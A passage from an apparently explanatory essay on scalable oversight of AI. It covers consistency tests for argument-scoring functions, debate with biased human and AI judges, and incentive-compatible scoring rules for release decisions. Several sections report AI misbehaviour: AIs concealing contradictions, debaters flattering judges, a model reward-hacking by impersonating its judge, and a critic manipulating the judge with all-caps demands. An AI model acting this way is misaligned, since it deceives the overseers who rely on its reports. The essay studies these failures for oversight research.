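Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that five votes from a small Qwen3 model raised its accuracy from 46.3% to only 48.2%. Mixing judges of different ability seems more promising, because Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of weaker open-weight ones. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, a panel of only the three leading judges from different companies was more accurate, at 93.3%.

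Shared errors can also lean towards one verdict. Kohli found that when all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were wrongly saying that one statement contradicted the other, although "contradiction" was the right answer for only 16.5% of the pairs. The judges leaned towards a type of answer, not a conclusion that somebody wants. Barstad's permitted functions would probably be less independent than these panels, since they could all use the same few systems to predict what reviewers think.

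### Claims that overseers can check

Barstad's other test can expose a bias that all the permitted functions share. The operators ask an AI to write high-scoring arguments for false claims that the operators can easily disprove. A claim might concern the output of a program, the result of a safe experiment, or existing data that the AI hasn't seen. One success shows that the function can give false claims high scores.

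Testing the function on arguments about earlier models whose outcomes are known could catch the function that discounts past failures, which the higher-level test missed after the company added its rule. Suppose the company has records of 20 earlier models, five of which failed tests before release and caused trouble afterwards. If the function gives a high score to an argument that one of those five was safe, the operators have found the problem without needing a rival function.

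Overseers can sometimes create a case where they know the right answer. Miao and colleagues shuffled their immigration data to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare, so the right answer was "no effect". Agents with opposite beliefs still reported opposite effects. The gap between the two sides was 0.008, compared with 0.020 on the real data, so a good part of the original disagreement could have come from the agents' choices alone.

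It is harder to tell whether good results on checkable claims carry over to claims that can't be checked. Barstad suggests practising on questions whose answers the operators already know. The operators would set some aside and let AIs compete to write functions that do well on the others. If the winning functions also do well on the questions set aside, that is evidence that the restrictions produce functions that generalise.

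If a function makes no mistakes on 300 questions drawn at random from some pool, the overseers can be about 95% confident that its error rate in that pool is below 1%. That confidence doesn't extend to questions about a superhuman system, because they are not in the pool. A function that is accurate about every system people have tested, but favours "safe" for anything more capable, would have the same perfect record.

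Barstad wants no part of a function to receive information that shows whether a question can be checked. That seems feasible for claims about small pieces of code, where a step about a tested program can look exactly like a step about an untested one. It is much harder for a claim such as "this model will not deceive its operators after release", because the subject shows that nobody can check it yet.

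### Searches that find nothing

When an AI finds no conflicting pair, the operators need to know how hard it looked. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a pair exists. If the AI would find an existing pair 90% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to 9%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 41%.

The search is large because a function that may use any selection from 40 approved meta-questions has about a trillion possible selections, even before anyone sets a weight. Miao's experiment shows how a brief search can mislead. In the first of the ten rounds, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. Their results diverged as they kept trying new models, and diverged further when they chose which one to report. An overseer who had stopped them after the first round would have concluded that their beliefs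 made no difference.

An AI may also find a pair and conceal it, for example because it wants the operators to trust a function that it has biased. Barstad proposes making AIs compete. An AI that proposes a function would bet that nobody can find a contradiction, and would lose points if a rival found one. In another game, a rival would try to add nodes to a finished argument network until the combined network supported contradictory conclusions. One rival that tries its best is enough to expose a pair that every other AI conceals. But if the rivals are copies of one model, or learned similar goals in training, they might all have the same reason to stay silent.

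The operators could measure the AI's effort by planting conflicting pairs and counting how many it reports. This would detect laziness better than deception, because an AI that recognised the planted pairs could report those and hide the others.

A set of functions can also avoid contradiction by having little reach. In the toy example, the function that accepts only claims about code never contradicts another function about the release because it never supports an answer. Once the company banned discounting passed tests, only one permitted function could reach a verdict on the release, so no two could conflict. Barstad already wants operators to measure reach, but a total across all questions could hide this problem if most of the questions were about mathematics. Operators would need to know how many substantially different functions reach the question they care about.

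### Good arguments on both sides

Steiner rejects an assumption behind all of these tests, that good arguments should not be able to support contradictory conclusions. He thinks this treats arguments only as the result of thinking, when people also use them to think. Someone still working out a question should be able to consider a good argument for one answer and then a good argument against it.

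The contradiction test can reject a function that scores evidence correctly. Suppose a model passed 98 of its 100 safety tests, which multiplies the odds that it is safe by eight. There are also signs that it recognised the tests, which divide those odds by eight. Both arguments are strong, and overseers who started out 50% confident that the model was safe should end at 50%. A function that scores how strongly an argument supports its conclusion should give both arguments a high score, and would then fail the contradiction test. This may be why the function that fully counted both kinds of evidence was eliminated in the toy example.

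In reply, Barstad distinguishes two ways of being convinced. A suggestive argument leads people to tentatively accept its conclusion. A firm argument, like a mathematical proof, shows that the conclusion follows from its assumptions. Good suggestive arguments can conflict, but when two firm arguments do, at least one contains a false assumption or a mistake. Barstad compares firm arguments to the solid materials a skyscraper needs, even if it also includes some wood.

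His scheme still allows for uncertainty, because an argument can conclude "probably safe" by firm steps. In the example, an argument could combine both pieces of evidence and conclude that the model is 50% likely to be safe. If another argument used the same evidence and assumptions to reach 90%, the two would conflict, and one would contain a mistake. The contradiction test makes sense for conclusions like these, which take all the evidence into account.

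This moves much of the disagreement into the assumptions. Two firm arguments may reach 50% and 90% because they assume different things about how much a safety test reveals, and a scoring function has to score those assumptions too. Where there are no firm arguments, a contradiction under a single function may only mean that the evidence is mixed.

The higher-level test withstands Steiner's objection better. Discounting old failures and discounting passed tests may both be reasonable. But if the answer depends on which discount is used, a high score under either function is weak evidence.

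### Consistency checks on AI models

When a model states its conclusions as probabilities, overseers can test whether they are consistent. If a model gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise and also a 60% chance that it won't, someone can sell it a bet on each outcome for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if it wins. The seller collects $1.20, pays out $1 whatever happens, and keeps 20 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

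Current models do well on the simplest consistency checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models gave sensible probabilities to outcomes that rule each other out, and to outcomes where one implies another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against models' stock market forecasts. It found that the forecasts were less consistent when the events had more complex logical connections, even for models that did well on simpler tasks.

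Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a rule that resembles combining the nodes of an argument. Suppose a model thinks that a news source is 60% likely to be careful, and that a report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 40% if it isn't. It should then think the report is 70% likely to be true (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4). Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers separately, on questions with known answers. When asked directly for the final probability, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave answers within 2 percentage points, on average, of what their other answers implied. Claude Haiku 5.5, the least consistent of the seven, was off by roughly 9 points when the probability was near 50%.

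The check was useful for finding errors. In every model, less consistent answers tended to be further from the truth, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, since two answers that disagree can't both be right. But for probabilities near 50%, even the most consistent answers were typically off by about 5 to 10 percentage points.

Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings, which helps to separate unstable answers from settled mistakes. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average, but GLM's inconsistencies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging over several wordings would reduce them. More of Gemini's stayed the same across wordings. A conclusion bias should also survive rewording, so overseers who test for it should look at what remains after averaging.

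Making a model more consistent can also make it more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a method that improves both consistency and accuracy by adjusting related forecasts together, using the reasoning behind each one. But improving on one consistency check doesn't guarantee improving on another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) ran ten checks on a small model before and after training it to forecast. Opportunities for guaranteed profit fell by 15% overall, but the model became less consistent on the check most like Barstad's, which covers claims and their negations.

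*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) compared models of different sizes and found that larger models looked more consistent partly because they had become "confidently degenerate", which the betting measure alone couldn't distinguish from real improvement. A model could assign 100% probability to everything in one consistent story and never offer bets that guarantee someone a profit, even if the whole story were false.

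## Opposing arguments and scores tied to outcomes

A model can give perfectly consistent answers that all favour the same wrong conclusion, so overseers also need an external way to counter bias. They could assign an advocate to argue for the unwelcome conclusion, or reward evaluators for being right, whichever conclusion that favours.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides who wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems stronger than humans, rewarding the system that wins. Yudkowsky's clever arguer could leave out every sign that pointed to box A, but an advocate for box A would bring them up. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

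Debate between ideal debaters could greatly extend what a judge can settle. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes how a debater who disputes a long argument can attack its weakest step, then the weakest part of that step, until the debate comes down to a claim that is easy to check. Irving and colleagues argued, by analogy with complexity theory, that a judge limited to quick computations could correctly answer any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that experts expect to include many with no quick solution. But *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a later objection, known as the problem of obfuscated arguments, that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest one has no short reply.

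Irving and colleagues left open whether debate would work on moral questions when the judge is biased.

### A judge who leans one way

A judge who adds t to the quality of the case for "safe" will decide for "safe" unless the case for "not safe" leads by more than t. With the bias of 0.3 from the earlier example, a case for "not safe" with a quality of 0.80 loses to a case for "safe" with a quality of 0.55, because it leads by only 0.25. If the opponent exposes a flaw that lowers the case for "safe" to 0.40, the lead grows to 0.40, and "not safe" wins by 0.80 to 0.70 even with the same bias added.

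The table shows how often this would happen if the true side's lead were normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Average lead of the true side | Fair judge wrong | Tilted judge wrong when the model is unsafe | Tilted judge wrong when the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (without debate) | 16% | 69% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 (with debate) | 2% | 31% | under 0.1% |

Here debate more than halves the tilted judge's mistakes about unsafe models, but the judge still clears nearly a third of them.

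Debate widens the lead when pointing out a real flaw is the best way to win over the judge. Suppose instead that each debater has room either to expose a flaw, which moves the judge by 0.1, or to flatter the judge, which moves the judge by 0.2. Both will choose flattery. If it works equally well for both, it cancels out, and the judge decides as if there had been no debate. If it works better for the debater arguing "safe" because the judge wants the release, the debate makes the judge's bias worse.

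If debaters can choose which side to defend, both might choose the side the judge already favors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using four AI models and 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They treated a model's answer as its belief if it stayed the same when they reworded the question. Then they described a judge who would probably disagree with that belief, and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. Overseers who want a debater to argue against the judge's view should therefore assign the sides.

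The real judge was an AI model told to be objective, and the debaters persuaded it more often when they argued for what they believed. That supports the idea that lying is a disadvantage in a debate. But when GPT-5 compared arguments that a single debater had written for both sides, it rated the ones against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. So a scoring function that rates clarity and relevance might favour arguments their author doesn't believe. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the debates led judges to the truth.

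### Human judges with strong beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from AI. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim. In others, a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. The table shows how often the participants were right.

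| Judges | Before and after a debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Its advantage over the single adviser was clear for mainstream judges, but for sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance. The single adviser did the most damage when mainstream judges started out right and it argued for a wrong answer. The judges kept the right answer in only 40% of those sessions. Beating the single adviser is a modest achievement, though, because its advice was wrong about half the time and no opponent challenged it.

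Carro and colleagues' larger follow-up, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), included 507 human judgments on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve. A single adviser made no significant difference. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

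Letting an opponent reply doesn't remove every unfair influence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who had committed a crime in a detective story. Slanted rhetoric on one side moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, even though the other side could reply and participants earned a bonus for naming the real culprit. The researchers had kept only rhetoric that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. Participants who correctly identified the slanted side were less likely to choose it, but only 30% identified it.

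None of these experiments gave judges a reason to want a particular answer, so they are better evidence about mistaken beliefs and persuasive style than about a judge who wants a release.

### AI judges with an assigned belief

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, and its setup was closer to the tilted judge. The researchers told each judge to hold a true or false general belief about the topic, then measured its accuracy before and after a debate.

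| Judge | With a true belief | With a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | improved | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | improved | 16.7% → 5.6% |

When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 judged with a false belief, debate moved them further from the truth. Even Gemini, which improved most, was wrong about four times in five. Some of this may be obedience rather than bias, because the judges were told to answer from the assigned viewpoint, though they were also told to change their minds if they heard good reasons.

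When the models had no assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Assigning a model an outlook doesn't always lower its accuracy. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, it reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 69.8% without those backgrounds and beliefs.

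Panels of judges can keep or spread an error. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, the only judge assigned a true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while the only judge assigned a false belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that combined different models and personas. These results agree with theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, which Carro and colleagues cite. In that work, systematic errors by judges can let dishonest debaters win, and more varied juries may reduce the risk.

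### When judges expect the AI to be right

Overseers often know what an AI has concluded before they start checking, and they may have good reason to trust it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people in this position. Both used difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, and the AI was right on 75% of them. Participants knew only that the AI was right most of the time.

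In the first study, 192 people could question an AI model before answering. Half of them first read arguments the model had generated for both answers. This half was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group did better than the model alone.

When the AI was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than the others, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance. They were also more cautious about trusting the AI, typically multiplying the odds they gave its answer by about 2.9, while the others multiplied them by about 5. Because the AI was usually right, this caution made their stated probabilities less accurate overall. Overseers might still accept that loss of accuracy, since their job is to catch the cases where the AI is wrong.

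The second study had no opposing advocate. It gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help overall, as those who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. In the first of two waves, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

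In both groups, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Finding nothing is weak evidence if the searcher doesn't know what a contradiction would look like. An opponent with the relevant knowledge could tell the searcher what to look for.

Neither study showed an overall benefit, but in the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) stress that they tested simple methods, not multi-round debate. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. On that experiment's factual questions, people may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they didn't. This strategy works less well as AI improves, because people will know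 fewer answers that the AI doesn't.

### Training against an opponent

Reward hacking means raising a reward without doing the task better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents it. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a criticism written by a second copy of the model. This second copy received a higher reward the less often the judge accepted the solution.

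Without the critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the solutions eventually became less accurate. The model learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and almost every answer contained these comments by 60% of the way through training. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and didn't decline afterwards. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

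However, the critic also learned to manipulate the judge. When its criticisms had no length limit, it won nearly every debate with wordy attacks. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, but it could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that even with the limit, the critic sometimes wrote in capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic" flaws. This concerned them less because they planned to keep only the solver after training. Instructions to accept correct solutions did not change what the critic eventually learned.

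Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to convince the judge of the truth, whether or not the solution was right. The critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. A judge with a strong preference would presumably be even harder to persuade. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate made solutions more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false criticisms.

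A critic is most useful when the judge can check the critic's claims. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debates with one-sided defences of an answer, using five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. On a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally, debate improved the judge's verdicts by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made almost no difference for the other two.

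In one success, a program was supposed to build a tree of n linked points whose branch sizes added up to a given total. It checked only that the total was at least n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The critic suggested trying n = 3 with a total of 3. The judge worked out that the smallest possible total was 5 and rejected the program, which it had previously accepted. In one failure, the critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong result for n = 0, but the judge imagined a line of code that handled this case and accepted the program anyway.

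The accompanying paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), gives two conditions for debate to help: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A counterexample that the judge can check may put one side so far ahead that a preference for the other can't change the result, but an argument about how a model will behave after release can rarely do this.

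### Does the truth pay?

A judge's accuracy doesn't show what a method rewards. If a judge believes everything an AI tells it and the AI is usually honest, the judge will usually be right, even though the AI would get the same reward for lying.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring the reward for honesty directly. Experimenters have an AI argue for the true answer and record the probability, p_true, that the judge then gives to that answer. In a separate run, the AI argues for the false answer, and they record the probability, p_false, that the judge gives to the false one. The agent score difference is

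ASD = log p_true − log p_false.

If the judge believes the honest AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the honest AI scores about 0.29 higher, so honesty is rewarded. If the judge believes everything, the two scores are equal.

For a biased judge, the average can be misleading. These invented figures describe a judge who leans towards "safe":

| The model is | p_true | p_false | ASD |
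|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Unsafe | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.47 |

If half of the models are safe, the difference averages 0.34, which suggests that an AI scores higher by being honest. But an AI arguing about an unsafe model scores higher by calling it safe. Overseers should therefore calculate the difference separately for each true answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that in an extreme case, where a judge ignores arguments altogether, an AI does best by telling the judge what the judge already believes.

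In a small experiment on 100 school mathematics problems, debate rewarded honesty more than any other method tested. Letting the judge talk with a single AI adviser did worse than having the judge ignore the AI. Measuring how much a method rewards honesty requires questions with known answers and an AI that can argue both sides convincingly on request, so a bias is easier to detect on past release decisions than on new ones.

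### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the probability they stated and what then happened. It is proper if forecasters expect the best score when they state the probability they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty of (r − o)², where r is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a judge believes that a model is 70% likely to be safe. The expected penalty for reporting r is

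0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r².

The judge's expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7, and 0.25 for a report of either 0.5 or 0.9. In general, a judge who believes the probability is p and reports r expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (r − p)², so any exaggeration raises it. If the penalty were the distance between r and the outcome o, exaggeration could lower it. A judge who believes 0.7 would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

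Someone who always reports 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the human judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. People who heard one adviser were right 60% of the time, but they were so confident when they were wrong that they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

A proper scoring rule gives judges a reason to report what they believe, but no information about what is true. When Recchia and colleagues offered $15 for each correct answer in the second wave of their freelancer study, accuracy was about 75%, compared with about 73% in the first wave. They also changed other instructions and didn't assign people to waves at random, so even this small difference may have had another cause.

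### When the judge has a stake

Suppose the company pays a judge $100 × (1 − Brier score) and releases any model that the judge rates at 0.95 or higher. A judge who believes the probability is 0.7 expects $79.00 for reporting 0.7 and $72.75 for reporting 0.95. The lie costs the judge $6.25 on average, so a judge who gains more than that from the release does better by lying.

The company could raise the $100 payment. But if the judge gains $10,000 from a release, the payment must exceed $160,000 to keep the judge honest when their true estimate is 0.7. When the estimate is 0.9, it must exceed $4 million, because exaggerating by 0.05 lowers the expected payment so little. However large the payment, a judge whose estimate is just below the threshold will still have a reason to lie.

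A stake in what happens to the model can also distort a report, even if the report has no effect on the release. Suppose the judge owns shares that will be worth $100,000 if the model proves safe and $20,000 if it doesn't, and the company pays $20,000 × (1 − Brier score). A judge who cares only about average income will still report 0.7. But a judge who dislikes risk can use a low report as insurance, since it pays more if the shares turn out to be worth less. If each doubling of wealth matters equally to the judge and the shares are all the judge owns, the best report is about 0.43, so this time the stake makes the model look less safe than the judge believes.

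In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), Craig Boutilier proposed that the decision maker adjust the expert's payment to cancel out what the expert gains from the decision. In the example, the company would deduct $10,000 from the judge's payment whenever it released the model. The judge's total reward would then depend only on accuracy, so the scoring rule would be proper again.

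This works perfectly only if the company knows the stake exactly. Boutilier also worked out limits on how much an expert will misreport when the decision maker knows the stake only roughly. Suppose the judge really gains $10,400, so that $400 remains after the deduction, and the accuracy payment is $160,000 × (1 − Brier score). Exaggerating by more than 0.05 would then cost the judge more than $400 on average, so only judges who believe at least 0.90 would claim 0.95. For an AI judge, overseers would have to measure how much it values a release relative to its reward for accuracy. It isn't clear how they could do this, especially if the AI had reason to hide the preference.

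The payment can even give a stake in the release decision to a judge who had none. If the company holds a model back, it may never learn whether the model would have been safe, so it might pay judges only after a release. A judge who believes the probability of safety is 0.7 would then earn nothing by reporting it honestly, but could expect $72.75 for reporting 0.95.

In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed that decision makers can solve this problem by sometimes choosing at random. For example, the company could release a random 1% of the models it would otherwise hold back, and multiply the judge's payment by 100 in those cases. On average, the judge would then earn the same for a given level of accuracy whatever the company decided. But the company would be deliberately releasing models it believed were dangerous. That might be acceptable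 inside a secure test environment, but not where a mistake could cause serious or permanent harm.

### Outcomes that nobody learns

Every version of this remedy works only if people eventually learn the outcome. Overseers can reward judges for accurately predicting whether a program will pass a test next week, but they can't score predictions about whether a superhuman system is hiding information unless someone finds out. A model might also behave well for years before it does harm, so the outcome could come long after the company needed the judge's estimate.

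The company could instead score judges against a panel's later verdict, but that would give them the same incentive as Prendergast's yes men, who earn more by matching the boss's opinion than by studying the question. Suppose the panel calls 90% of safe models safe, but also 60% of unsafe ones. A judge who thinks a model is 50% likely to be safe should expect the panel to call it safe 75% of the time. If the Brier score is based on the panel's verdict, the judge gets the best expected score by reporting 0.75 rather than 0.5.
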